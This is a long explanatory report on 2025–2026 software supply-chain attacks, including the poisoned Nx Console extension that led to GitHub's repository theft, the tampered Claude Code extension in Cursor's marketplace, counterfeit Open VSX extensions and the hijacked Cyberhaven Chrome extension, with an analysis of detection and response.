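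A delay only helps a company that knows about the theft. CrowdSec checked its developers' machines and found them clean, but TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) describes the infected computer as the former engineer's personal laptop. Companies often have no security software on such a machine and no way to inspect it. Even without knowing about the infection, CrowdSec could have made the token useless by closing the account when the engineer left or setting his extra access to end within a few days.

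Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, detected the attack on 11 May and quickly replaced a large number of GitHub tokens. It missed one, which belonged to an automated process it had wrongly judged to be unaffected. Attackers used that token to copy Grafana's code, then demanded money not to release it. The company refused to pay. According to Grafana Labs, the security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

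GitGuardian concludes that attackers now use stolen secrets faster than defenders can replace them. That fits the worm but not CrowdSec, which had up to 11 days to save its code by replacing one token. Grafana acted quickly, but its response failed because the list of what to replace was wrong. TanStack avoids that problem by advising anyone who installed a bad version to replace every credential the computer could reach, even if there is no sign that the malware took it.

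Jen Waltz, a security consultant whom TechTarget interviewed about CrowdSec, similarly recommends that when someone leaves a company, it cancel their sessions, tokens and SSH keys individually and remove the account last. She would also replace any shared password the person could have read, since closing the account doesn't change a password they may have copied.

The stolen repositories contained a second set of credentials for the thief to try. Someone tested CrowdSec's notification credential 87 days after the repositories were copied and a month before the code appeared on the forum, so at least one person was probably already searching the code while the company still believed it was private.

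## The poisoned Nx Console extension and GitHub's internal repositories

Attackers stole about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026 after malware reached one employee's computer through a code editor extension. The extension, Nx Console, had more than 2.2 million installs. It adds menus and buttons to VS Code for Nx, a tool that builds and tests large codebases. The attackers published the malicious version as an update under the genuine publisher's name, so engineers who already had the extension could receive it automatically. The most detailed account is Nx's postmortem, which Jack Hsu published on 21 May, three days after the attack.

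### How an attacker got Nx's credentials

The theft began with the TanStack packages on 11 May. At 20:43 UTC (all times below are UTC), an Nx contributor installed packages for a project outside Nx's own repositories. One of them was a malicious TanStack version published 77 minutes earlier.

The project had a release-age delay of seven days, which should have blocked it. But pnpm, the program that installed the packages, has supported the delay only since version 10.16, and the project's settings called for version 10.14. The older version ignored the delay without a warning, so the contributor was unprotected even though the delay appeared to be on in the project's settings.

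The malware stole the token that GitHub's command-line tool keeps on the computer. Any program running under the contributor's account could have read the token from a file, requested it from the tool or found it in the tool's memory, and Nx doesn't know which of these the malware did. Nx's engineers were supposed to keep this token in 1Password, a password manager that would supply it only when a command needed it. This contributor hadn't done so, and nobody checked whether engineers were following the rule.

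Fifty seconds after the installation started, the attacker used the token to add an automated job to Nx's code on GitHub. The job was meant to collect the whole organisation's secrets, and the attacker forged the author's address so that the change seemed to come from a trusted bot. The attacker then deleted the records of automated runs in several repositories.

TanStack's disclosure a few hours later didn't alert Nx, because Nx's own repositories were clean. Late on 15 May someone used the same token again, with different software. Nx thinks this could mean that someone had sold the token, that a second person was using it, or only that the attacker had changed tools.

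It is unclear when the attacker stopped using the stolen token. The last use in Nx's logs was just after midnight on 16 May. Nx says the token was in use for 5 days and 4 hours, but its timestamps come to about 4 days and 3 hours. Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, an analysis for the security firm StepSecurity, dates another malicious change to 03:18 on 18 May and attributes it to the stolen token. Whoever makes a change in Git can set its date, so the attacker may have added this one earlier. Nx's logs may also be incomplete, or the attacker may have had a second credential by then.

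### How long the malicious version was available

Microsoft's marketplace registered Nx Console 18.95.0 at 12:30 on 18 May, and the upload was authenticated as the contributor. Any core contributor could release the extension alone. Nx already required a second person to approve releases of its main products, but had overlooked the extension.

It isn't certain how the attacker went from having a GitHub token to publishing on the marketplace. According to Kurmi, the attacker built the extension on their own computer and uploaded it with a stolen marketplace token. Nx says only that the upload was authenticated as the contributor. The job planted on 11 May might have obtained the marketplace token, but Nx doesn't say whether the job collected any secrets.

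The upload passed Microsoft's automated checks, which included a basic malware scan. According to Kurmi, the attacker had added only about 2.8 kilobytes to a file of more than 7 megabytes. The added code downloaded the main malicious program later, so the scan had little to detect.

A maintainer noticed the release because the marketplace emails publishers whenever a new version goes up. The email arrived at 12:36, and the maintainer, who wasn't expecting a release, withdrew it at 12:47. Nx gives the time as about 11 minutes, counting from the email to the withdrawal. Counting from the upload at 12:30 to 12:48, when the marketplace registered the withdrawal, gives 18 minutes. That figure is better for working out who was exposed, and ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension* also uses it.

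The malicious version was available for longer on Open VSX. Nx found that Open VSX had carried the release from 12:33 to 13:09, about 36 minutes, although Kurmi had initially reported that it wasn't affected. Open VSX doesn't email publishers about uploads, and the maintainer thought of checking it only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace.

These differences matter to a company checking its computers. Kurmi tells engineers they may be affected if their editor was updating automatically between 12:36 and 12:47. By that advice, someone whose editor updated at 12:32, or who used Cursor at 13:00, would wrongly conclude they were safe. Nx's later advice covers 12:30 to 13:09.

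### How many computers installed it

Nx at first acknowledged that a "few users were compromised" (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. But Nx's usage data showed about 6,000 activations, or times the extension started running in an editor. On 20 May Nx changed its public advisory to warn that significantly more users might be affected than Microsoft's count suggested.

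The figures measure different things, and Nx was still trying to reconcile them with Microsoft when it published its postmortem. Nx suspects that Microsoft's count may leave out updates, which would explain most of the gap, since nearly everyone who got the malicious version would already have had the extension. But one computer can activate an extension more than once, so 6,000 activations don't necessarily mean 6,000 victims. The number of affected computers is probably much closer to the thousands than to 28. One of them belonged to a GitHub employee.

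### What happened when an engineer opened a project

The malicious code started when an engineer opened a workspace in VS Code. According to Kurmi, it launched a background task whose name suggested it was installing an add-on for AI tools. The task downloaded the main program, about 498 kilobytes of deliberately scrambled code, and ran it without asking the engineer. Nx Console then kept working as usual.

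The attacker had stored the main program in Nx's official repository on GitHub, in a commit (a recorded change) that belonged to no branch. Someone browsing the project's code would not have seen it, but a computer with the commit's identifier could download it. The download would have looked to a network monitor like an engineer's editor fetching Nx's code from GitHub. The attacker had also put a former contributor's name on the commit and written a message warning that deleting it within 24 hours would trigger a program that erases data. Kurmi thinks the threat was fake and meant to delay anyone who found the commit.

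The program copied itself into a separate background process, so closing the editor wouldn't necessarily have stopped it. It encrypted what it collected and could send it out over an ordinary web connection, through GitHub, or hidden in the requests that computers make to look up internet addresses. Most software companies, and GitHub especially, could hardly have blocked connections to GitHub.

On Macs the program also installed a backdoor that checked every hour for new instructions. In at least three cases the backdoor failed because the computer lacked Python software it needed. Kurmi warns that this didn't protect the victims' passwords and keys, because the program had already finished collecting data.

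### The secrets it looked for

The program searched for a wider range of credentials than a thief would need just to copy code. The kinds that Nx and Kurmi list are these:

| Kind of secret | Where the program looked | What it could give a thief |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Settings files, saved Git credentials, environment variables and the memory of running programs | Repositories that the engineer can open |
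| npm tokens | npm's settings file | The right to publish the engineer's packages |
| Cloud keys | Saved Google credentials and several Amazon services that issue or store keys | Cloud servers, files and databases |
| Vault and Kubernetes tokens | Known file locations and login services | A company's shared secrets and groups of servers |
| SSH keys, project secrets and Docker settings | The engineer's files | Remote machines, databases and private software images |
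| 1Password vaults | 1Password's command-line tool | Any password or key that the signed-in engineer could retrieve |
| Claude Code settings | The assistant's folder in the engineer's home directory | Keys and details of connected tools, if the engineer had put them there |

Nx now bans direct use of GitHub's command-line tool on its developers' computers and wants engineers to run it through a password manager. That keeps the token out of a file that any program can read. But the malicious extension could also list and retrieve secrets through 1Password if the engineer had a session open when it ran. The change still helps because a thief would need to catch an open session.

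Kurmi suggests that this may be one of the first supply-chain attacks designed to take the settings and credentials of AI coding assistants, though the TanStack malware had looked for AI tools a week earlier. These settings are worth stealing because they can contain a key for a paid AI service or show which company systems an assistant can reach.

### Valid proof of origin on malicious software

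The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records, so the Nx contributor could have checked a package's record and found nothing wrong. Nx writes that the malicious versions were indistinguishable from legitimate releases.

A provenance record on npm works roughly as follows. When a project's release script runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub gives the script a short-lived token that identifies it and its repository. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate for that identity in exchange for the token. The release system then signs a statement that includes the package's hash (a short value calculated from its contents) and identifies the code and script that produced the package. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. An engineer's computer can later calculate the hash of the package it received and compare it with the one in the statement. If someone altered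 the package on the way, the two hashes won't match.

This check proves which system produced a file and that nobody has altered the file since. It can't detect tampering that happened earlier, and the TanStack attacker was already inside the system that produced the files, so the signatures were genuine.

The program delivered through Nx Console included code for repeating the attack through other packages. Kurmi found that it could use stolen npm publishing tokens to get signing certificates and produce valid provenance for packages of the attacker's choosing, but doesn't report that anyone used this code. Still, a company can't treat a valid signature as evidence that a package is safe when the attacker may have stolen the release system's credentials.

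Provenance still helps against a simpler attack. If a thief steals a maintainer's npm password and uploads a package from a laptop, the package won't carry a record from the project's normal release system, so a careful customer can reject it. According to Kurmi, the attacker built the Nx Console extension locally, which is close to this case. A rule that accepted only extensions built by Nx's release system might have stopped that upload. But one contributor could release a version alone, so an attacker with that person's access might well have been able to run the official release and get a valid record.

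For this reason, Nx's main fix was to require approval for each Nx Console release from someone other than the person who started it. This would have made the attack on Nx harder, but it probably would not have stopped the attack on TanStack, where the maintainer who triggered the release had no reason to suspect the altered files in the cache.

Nx concludes that an engineer's only defence against a compromised release system is to wait before installing anything new. It also argues that its own incident required four failures: the TanStack attack, the ignored release-age delay, the readable GitHub token and the release that needed only one person. Nx says that fixing any one of them would have prevented the incident. This is convincing for the first two, since without either the malware would not have run on the contributor's computer. It is less certain for the token, because the malware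 also searched for other credentials, one of which might have given the attacker another way in.

Nx also had a week in which it could have noticed the intruder. Its GitHub audit log showed that records of automated runs had been deleted, but nobody was watching the log. Nx now monitors it for such events. On 18 May, Nx withdrew the extension from Microsoft's marketplace 11 minutes after the email. The postmortem dates the removal of the contributor's access to the opening of an internal incident channel at 13:58, more than an hour later. Nx published its warning to users at 17:01.

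### The theft from GitHub

GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) includes its first post about the breach, dated 20 May, which says the company detected and contained the compromise of an employee's device on Monday 18 May. The post attributes the compromise to a poisoned third-party VS Code extension but does not name it. The Japanese version, *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (Wales, 2026), links its mention of the extension to Nx's security advisory. Because Alexis Wales is GitHub's chief information security officer, this is the company's own identification of the extension. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) names Nx Console 18.95.0 explicitly.

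According to Sophos, a security company, the extension collected tokens and other secrets from the employee's development environment, and the attacker used stolen credentials to clone the repositories, which held proprietary source code, deployment scripts and internal configuration. GitHub confirms in its post that repositories were stolen through activity on the compromised device, but it doesn't specify which credential the attacker used.

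The figure of 3,800 repositories came from TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, which claimed the breach. GitHub called the claim "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far, meaning the number is about right. The Canadian Centre later gave the figure without that qualification, but offered no separate count. Some early reports said about 4,000. GitHub had little reason to confirm an inflated count of its own losses, so 3,800 is a reasonable estimate, and more reliable than TeamPCP's unconfirmed figure for Mistral.

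GitHub doesn't say when the copying started or finished. The malicious extension wasn't on either marketplace before 12:30 on 18 May, and GitHub spent that Monday and part of Tuesday replacing its critical secrets. Unless the attacker had another way in, the copying took a day or so at most and may have taken only a few hours. Copying 3,800 repositories one after another at ten seconds each would take more than ten hours, but a program can copy many at once.

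According to ITPro, TeamPCP offered the material for $50,000 and said it would release the data for free if nobody made an offer. The group reportedly didn't demand a ransom from GitHub. The price was about $13 a repository, which suggests that the group thought most of them were worth little or wanted a quick sale.

GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside its internal repositories, such as customers' own code. It acknowledged that some internal repositories contained information from customers, including excerpts of support conversations, and promised to notify anyone affected.

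### GitHub's response and the new signing key

GitHub removed the malicious extension, isolated the employee's device and started replacing secrets the same day, beginning with the ones that could do the most damage. The company also kept searching its logs and checking that the replacement had worked.

On 26 May, eight days after the theft, GitHub announced that it was also replacing the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub signs each release with a private key, and a customer's server checks the signature with the matching public key when someone starts an update by hand. A thief with the private key could sign a malicious update, but would still have to get an administrator to download and install it.

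GitHub didn't say that the attacker had copied the key. It said it was replacing the key because of the repositories involved and out of "an abundance of caution", much as OpenAI had said about its app certificates two weeks earlier. But GitHub asked all of its server customers to act immediately, and it may have been unable to rule out that someone could use the stolen code to get the key. It said that all the software it was hosting was valid.

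To replace this key, each customer's administrator had to run a script from GitHub that installed the new public key. GitHub published the script's hash so that administrators could check the script first. Until the script was run, a server would reject future updates, including security fixes, and would keep trusting anything signed with the old private key. Customers of GitHub's cloud service didn't need to do anything.

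GitHub also advised Enterprise Server customers to prepare for more frequent security updates over the following months, but didn't explain why. The company may have wanted to fix flaws in its source code before people who had a copy found them.

On 29 May, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued an alert advising organisations to check their build logs for unexpected copying of repositories, especially by automated accounts. It advised those that found the malicious extension to replace any credentials exposed on developers' machines between 11 and 20 May. It also recommended turning off automatic extension updates in high-security environments and allowing only approved developer tools. The alert lists Nx Console 18.96.0 and later as safe, but Nx gives 18.100.0 as the first patched version, and Nx's number is the better one to follow.

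### What GitHub hasn't explained

GitHub promised to publish a fuller report when its investigation was complete. That promise was still in its post on 13 June, and searches find no such report. GitHub has not publicly explained how an attacker got access to about 3,800 repositories through one employee's computer.

Several explanations are plausible. GitHub may let most of its engineers read most of its code, as many software companies do, in which case an ordinary employee's token would have been enough. The employee may have had a job that gave them unusually wide access. The computer could also have held a token for an automated account, or the attacker could have found more credentials in the first repositories they copied. Each would call for a different fix, from limiting what every engineer can read to removing one token from a laptop. GitHub's decision to replace its critical secrets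 is consistent with all of them.

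## The altered Claude Code extension and the marketplaces that distribute such software

The attacker who poisoned Nx Console uploaded the malicious version as one of the extension's real contributors. The attacker who distributed the tampered Claude Code extension in October 2026 apparently had no access to Anthropic's accounts, and instead altered the copy that Cursor's marketplace kept on its own servers. Engineers who used the Cursor editor could then receive it as an ordinary update.

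### How the marketplaces are connected

Every extension has an identifier made up of a publisher's name and a product name, such as anthropic.claude-code. The editor uses it to find the extension in a marketplace and to check for new versions. The identifier is unique only within one marketplace, so a publisher who owns a name in Microsoft's marketplace doesn't automatically own it anywhere else.

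VS Code gets its extensions from Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft publishes the code on which VS Code is based, and other companies have used it to build their own editors, including Cursor and Windsurf. These editors can run most VS Code extensions, but according to Help Net Security, the terms of Microsoft's marketplace limit it to Microsoft's own products. The other editors rely instead on Open VSX, which the Eclipse Foundation runs.

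Open VSX became Cursor's default source of extensions in June 2025, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, and Cursor delivers them from a cache on servers it controls. A new version of Claude Code therefore passes from Anthropic to Open VSX, then to Cursor's cache and finally to the engineer's computer. An attacker could alter it at any of these points, and the engineer would see the same name and publisher.

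Editors built on Microsoft's VS Code inherited its list of recommended extensions. Koi found that many of these extensions didn't exist on Open VSX, so anyone could have registered their names there. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* lists Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae among the affected editors.

A user described a similar case in *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum. The user had the vscode-checkpoints extension in VS Code. When Cursor automatically transferred the user's extensions, it installed one with the same identifier from Open VSX, where a stranger had claimed the publisher's name. The user unscrambled its code with an AI model's help and concluded that it sent data to an outside website. This is only one user's analysis, but it shows how an engineer can end up with a counterfeit extension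 without choosing any new software.

### What the marketplaces check

Marketplaces identify publishers mainly by access token, so they treat anything uploaded with a valid token as the publisher's work. In October 2025 Wiz found that the publishers of several extensions, in both Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX, had accidentally left their tokens in public repositories. Anyone who found one could have released a malicious update. *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the foundation revoked a small number of tokens and attributed the leaks to developers' mistakes, not a breach of Open VSX.

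The Eclipse Foundation also decided to shorten the default lifetime of tokens and make them easier to revoke. It worked with Microsoft on a distinctive prefix for new tokens, which helps scanning tools find leaked ones in public code. Its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) also announced an automated scan of each extension at publication. Before users can download an extension, the scan checks it for patterns of malicious code and for passwords or keys left in its files.

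Scans like this miss a good deal of malware. Microsoft's marketplace was already scanning uploads when it accepted the malicious Nx Console. In November 2025 it had already accepted an extension whose description, according to TechRadar's *Malicious AI-made extension with ransomware capabilities*, said that it automatically compressed, uploaded and encrypted users' files. The researcher who found the extension reported it to Microsoft, which later removed it, but it was still available about eight hours after he published his findings. The extension targeted only a folder named "testing", so it may have been a test of Microsoft's review process and may have harmed few people.

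A scan at publication can't detect changes made afterwards. If the file in Cursor's cache differs from the one on Open VSX, the Open VSX scan didn't examine the cached file. Comparing the two files' hashes would reveal the change, unless the attacker could also alter the hash used for the comparison.

### How the attacker reached Cursor's marketplace

Cursor's first notice, on 29 October, didn't explain how the attacker had got in. The company published a fuller report on 13 November (Le Monde Informatique, *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque*, 2026). According to that report, the attack began at Fireworks AI, a supplier Cursor used to train and run AI models. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area the two companies shared. "An attacker obtained an access key we had issued to Fireworks," Cursor wrote (quoted in Rojas, *Cursor traces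 marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, 2026).

The key could read files but not change them. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the storage area held records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, and some of the records contained working credentials. The attacker used these to get into online services that Cursor relied on, and reached archived code repositories that weren't in production use, some customer support data, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

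TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* says that the attacker took the source code along with the other data. So the one theft of code that Cursor has acknowledged was from its own repositories, and the attacker didn't need the malicious extension for it. The session records came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users, none of whom had turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's data out of model training. The attacker needed only a handful of old credentials. Cursor had followed the principle of least privilege by making the key read-only, but a thief with read-only access can still use any passwords it exposes.

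Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity, and the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. According to TecnoAndroid, the attacker already had another credential that could publish to the extension marketplace. On 29 October the attacker used it to place altered copies of Claude Code in Cursor's cache. In May, Grafana Labs had similarly replaced many tokens quickly but missed one.

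Fireworks has described the incident more narrowly. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company detected an intruder who had used internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. The company found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or queries. That can be true of Fireworks' own systems even if one of the variables held a key to a customer's storage elsewhere. If the attacker got Cursor's key this way, about three weeks passed between the theft at Fireworks and the malicious extension.

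Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November. In several incidents, the thieves wanted keys to AI models, which they used to run up large bills for the victims. Wiz found no shared vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group, so the person who altered the extension may have had no part in most of the other incidents.

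### What the added code did

The attacker changed a single file. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found 66 lines added at the start of the extension's main program, followed by the normal code. The Claude Code program packaged with the extension was the official one. The added lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the engineer never opened a conversation with Claude. If a step in the added code failed, the code hid the error and let the real extension start, so the assistant worked as usual.

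The code first sent the attacker the names of variables that looked like credentials, along with the computer's name, the user's name, the operating system, the location of the home folder, the folder in use, the public IP address and the email address set in Git. Engineers usually set their work address in Git, so the attacker could probably tell which companies the victims worked for. The code took no source code by itself, and OpenSourceMalware found that it ignored any reply from the attacker's server and didn't download further programs.

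The code then tried to give the attacker remote access. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys the computer accepts and tried to turn on the computer's SSH service. Home routers and company firewalls normally block connections from outside, so the code also opened a connection out to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to connect back in. Firewalls tend to allow this technique, called a reverse tunnel, because the first connection comes from inside.

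Finally, the code set the tunnel to restart with the computer and to retry its connection about once a minute, which is called persistence. The start-up entries had names that looked like parts of the operating system. They sat outside the extension's folder, so uninstalling Claude Code didn't remove them.

Errors in the code and the lack of administrator rights would have kept the attacker from logging in to most machines. Cursor's *Security notice* says that the extension still added the key, installed the start-up entries and sent the machine's details. Phorion warned that a Mac on which the user had already turned on remote login was open to the attacker. Cursor got the attacker's server taken offline, which stopped the tunnels and the reports, but it still told affected users to replace every credential the computer could reach. Cursor says the incident didn't affect customers' code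 repositories, but this presumably covers only repositories Cursor can access, not the copies on engineers' own disks.

Cursor's test for infection searches the computer's list of accepted SSH keys for an entry labelled svc-telemetry and reports the machine as unaffected if there is none. That result will be right for nearly everyone, but the malicious code kept running after a failed step, so it could have sent a computer's details without adding the key.

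Ordinary security checks would have helped little, since the extension's name and publisher were genuine. The head of research at Manifold Security, a security company, told Help Net Security that a coding extension planting SSH keys "should be caught in seconds" by software that monitors behaviour. Koi's argument that a monitor can't distinguish an extension's activity from an engineer's normal work is weaker here, because few extensions have reason to add an SSH key. Still, the malicious version stayed available for 11 hours, so either few affected computers had such monitoring or it didn't raise an alarm that reached Cursor.

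### Which marketplace distributed it

The first reports appear to have named the wrong marketplace, Open VSX, which Cursor has since cleared. Early on 30 October, OpenSourceMalware wrote that the malicious version had been published there, possibly through a compromised publisher account, but acknowledged that the origin of the files it had examined wasn't established. Phorion also reported finding the package on Open VSX. Manifold's head of research disputed that Open VSX had been affected, and Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) placed the package in Cursor's marketplace.

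Cursor later reported that the attack hadn't compromised Open VSX or Anthropic's genuine extension. Microsoft, which published its own analysis on 30 October, said that neither its marketplace nor npm had distributed the malicious package. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Anthropic also confirmed to Microsoft that nobody had breached Anthropic's systems. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports that Anthropic said the same of its employees' laptops.

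Each company has an interest in clearing its own systems, but Cursor's account is the most believable because the company blames its own marketplace. The confusion may have started because extensions in Cursor normally come from Open VSX, so a researcher who obtained the file through Cursor could easily have assumed that Open VSX had supplied it. That doesn't fully explain Phorion's report, which describes the package as being on Open VSX itself.

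If Open VSX had distributed the malicious version, users of Windsurf and other editors would also have been at risk. According to Cursor, only its own users were. They were exposed from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October (09:27 to 20:35 UTC).

Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and the company later added 2.1.312 for both Windows and macOS. Anyone who had 2.1.312 and read only the first notice would have had no reason to check. The added code could also run on Linux, but Cursor found altered copies only for Windows and macOS.

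An automatic email alerted Nx to its malicious release. Anthropic presumably received no such email about the altered extension, because changing a file in Cursor's cache isn't a release.

### Counterfeits of popular tools

Most attackers can't get into a marketplace's servers or a publisher's account, but they can upload an extension under a tempting name. On 27 January 2026, a counterfeit AI assistant for Moltbot, a fast-growing open-source assistant formerly called Clawdbot, appeared in Microsoft's marketplace. The Moltbot project had no VS Code extension, so engineers had no genuine one to compare it with. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) describes how the counterfeit ran each time the editor started and installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program. The attackers had configured ScreenConnect to connect to their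 server, which gave them lasting access to the computer. Microsoft has removed the extension.

Even when a genuine extension exists, a counterfeit can rank above it in search results. SC Media describes a counterfeit of an extension for Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on blockchains. The security firm Kaspersky found that the counterfeit appeared fourth in an Open VSX search and the genuine extension eighth, although the genuine one had more downloads (61,000 against 54,000). The counterfeit may have ranked higher because it had been updated more recently. It had none of the features it advertised, and it installed software that steals browser and cryptocurrency data. One developer who installed it in Cursor lost about $500,000.

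After Open VSX removed one counterfeit extension, another appeared with exactly the same name as the real one. Its publisher's name had a capital I in place of a lowercase L, and the two letters look the same in Cursor's font.

The 77 counterfeit extensions found on Open VSX in July and August 2026 did less damage, as far as is known. They collected details of the machines and repositories they reached, but are not known to have taken source code. An attacker could use such details to choose which company to attack next.

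Companies can install extensions automatically, so some of these may have arrived without an engineer choosing them. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* advises such companies to reject packages from unverified Open VSX publishers. It also warns that removing an extension from the marketplace doesn't clean the computers that already have it.

Pluto Security (2026) found another campaign on Open VSX that June. The attackers republished or imitated genuine extensions, and many copies listed the real project's repository as their source. Some used the names of AI products, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and others posed as database or document tools. An engineer who checked the listed repository would have found harmless code, but nothing guarantees that a package contains the code in the repository it names.

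### GlassWorm and stolen publishing accounts

In October 2025 Koi found malware in Open VSX extensions and named it GlassWorm. It steals developers' credentials, which attackers can use to publish more malicious extensions. In January 2026 GlassWorm reached engineers through releases from a developer's compromised account.

The Eclipse Foundation objected to calling GlassWorm a "self-replicating worm" because it must steal credentials before it can spread. That objection is weak by itself, since the TanStack malware also had to steal credentials before it published infected packages without anyone's help. The important question is whether GlassWorm could publish by itself or needed a person to use the stolen credentials. If it needed a person, it would spread more slowly, and a marketplace would have more time to revoke the tokens.

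### How many extensions are malicious

The number of extensions that Edirimannage and colleagues counted as suspicious is a poor estimate of how many are malicious. The genuine Claude Code reads files, runs commands and sends code to a language model, all of which could look suspicious in an unknown extension. The altered version did the same things and differed from the genuine one by 66 lines.

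Counts based on behaviour can also miss malicious extensions. Pluto Security identified 43 versions containing direct signs of the campaign's malware. Another 15 matched the campaign's pattern and were still available, but contained no malware when the firm examined them. These could have been harmless versions meant to attract users before a malicious update, or copies that the attackers never used.

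The share of extensions confirmed as malware is much lower than the study's 5.6 per cent. Microsoft removed 110 extensions in 2025, up to June, or about 0.2 per cent of the number in the study, although the marketplace's size will have changed since the researchers collected their sample. Microsoft can count only the malware that it or somebody else has noticed, so the real share is probably higher.

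The number of victims is even harder to measure. GlassWorm's reported download count was 35,800, but the Eclipse Foundation says that bots and the attackers' efforts to look popular had inflated it. The second counterfeit Solidity extension appeared to have 2 million downloads, far more than the extension it copied. Microsoft's install count for Nx Console was probably too low.

Cursor's figure for the altered Claude Code extension is more reliable, because the company counted users who had requested particular versions from its cache. Cursor gives 5,000 as a maximum, whereas Punto Informatico reports that about 5,000 users installed the extension. Some of the users Cursor counted may have received a clean copy, since the company says only that they "potentially received the malicious build".

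## Browser extensions: Cyberhaven's hijacked update and the copying of AI chats

The attacker who altered Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace reached engineers through an ordinary update. Almost two years earlier, another attacker did the same in Chrome's store with an extension from Cyberhaven, a Californian company that sells data-loss prevention, software that stops employees from moving company data to places it shouldn't go. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), the extension can detect an attempt to copy files from an important database into an insecure online tool, then block it or ask the employee for a reason. For about a day at Christmas 2024, a malicious version stole data from Cyberhaven's customers.

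### How the attacker got permission to publish

Cyberhaven (2024) published a first analysis on 27 December. The attack began with an email to the extension's publicly listed support address. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*, the email claimed that the store might remove the extension for breaking its policies, and included a link for accepting the policies. A Cyberhaven employee followed the link on 24 December.

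The link led to a genuine Google page where users can let an outside application act on their account. Such pages use OAuth, which gives the application its own token, so the user never has to reveal a password. The attacker's application was called "Privacy Policy Extension". Once the employee approved it, the attacker could publish extensions in the store under Cyberhaven's name.

The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Advanced Protection, Google's strongest account safeguards. Neither helped, and the employee saw no request for a second factor. A second factor confirms that the person signing in is the real user, and here the real user gave permission.

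Cyberhaven's chief executive, Ting (2024), wrote in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the attack had compromised the employee's credentials, but according to the company's analysis, the Google credentials were safe. The analysis is more specific and fits the use of OAuth better. The difference affects the response because changing a password doesn't necessarily cancel an application's access.

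The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed the store's security review, and Chrome began installing it automatically.

### How long the malicious version ran

The malicious code was active from 01:32 UTC on 25 December to 02:50 on 26 December, just over 25 hours. That was long enough for Chrome's automatic updates to reach most browsers in use, but many of the customers' computers were probably switched off for the holiday.

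Ting says Cyberhaven's security team detected the attack at 23:54 on 25 December and removed the malicious version within an hour. The response was quick, but the code had already been running for more than 22 hours, and it stayed active for about two hours after the removal, presumably in browsers that hadn't yet received the clean replacement. Cyberhaven notified affected customers at 10:09 on 26 December, about ten hours after detecting the attack. Some customers later said the message had gone to spam or to the wrong person.

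Nx withdrew its poisoned extension within minutes because a maintainer read an automatic email about the release. Chrome's store sends such emails only to individual users of the publishing account. After the attack, Cyberhaven began forwarding them to its security team, according to its *Final analysis* (2025). The company also stopped employees from approving outside applications without a security review and removed several senior developers' permanent publishing access. Either of the last two changes would probably have prevented the attack, if the employee who followed the link was one of those developers.

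### What the attacker was looking for

The attacker's code had two parts. One contacted the attacker's server and downloaded settings, including which website to target. The other ran inside web pages and collected data from that site. On the many machines Cyberhaven examined, the site was Facebook.

When a signed-in user opened Facebook, the extension collected their access token, cookies, and details of any business and advertising accounts. It also watched for QR codes when the user clicked on a page. Cyberhaven thinks the attacker wanted the codes to get past Facebook's second-factor checks or its tests for automated visitors. Hijacked advertising accounts are worth money because criminals can run adverts at the owner's expense.

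The reported target was therefore not source code, and Cyberhaven concluded that the attack wasn't aimed specifically at the company or its customers. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that Cyberhaven hired, confirmed the technical findings. It also identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign might have compromised.

Ting's early statement mentioned logins to AI platforms as a second target. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) partly explains this. A few machines received a different configuration, which contained addresses for ChatGPT but also disabled the code that sent data out. Cyberhaven and Booz Allen Hamilton suspect that this configuration came by mistake from another hijacked extension, because some of the others targeted ChatGPT.

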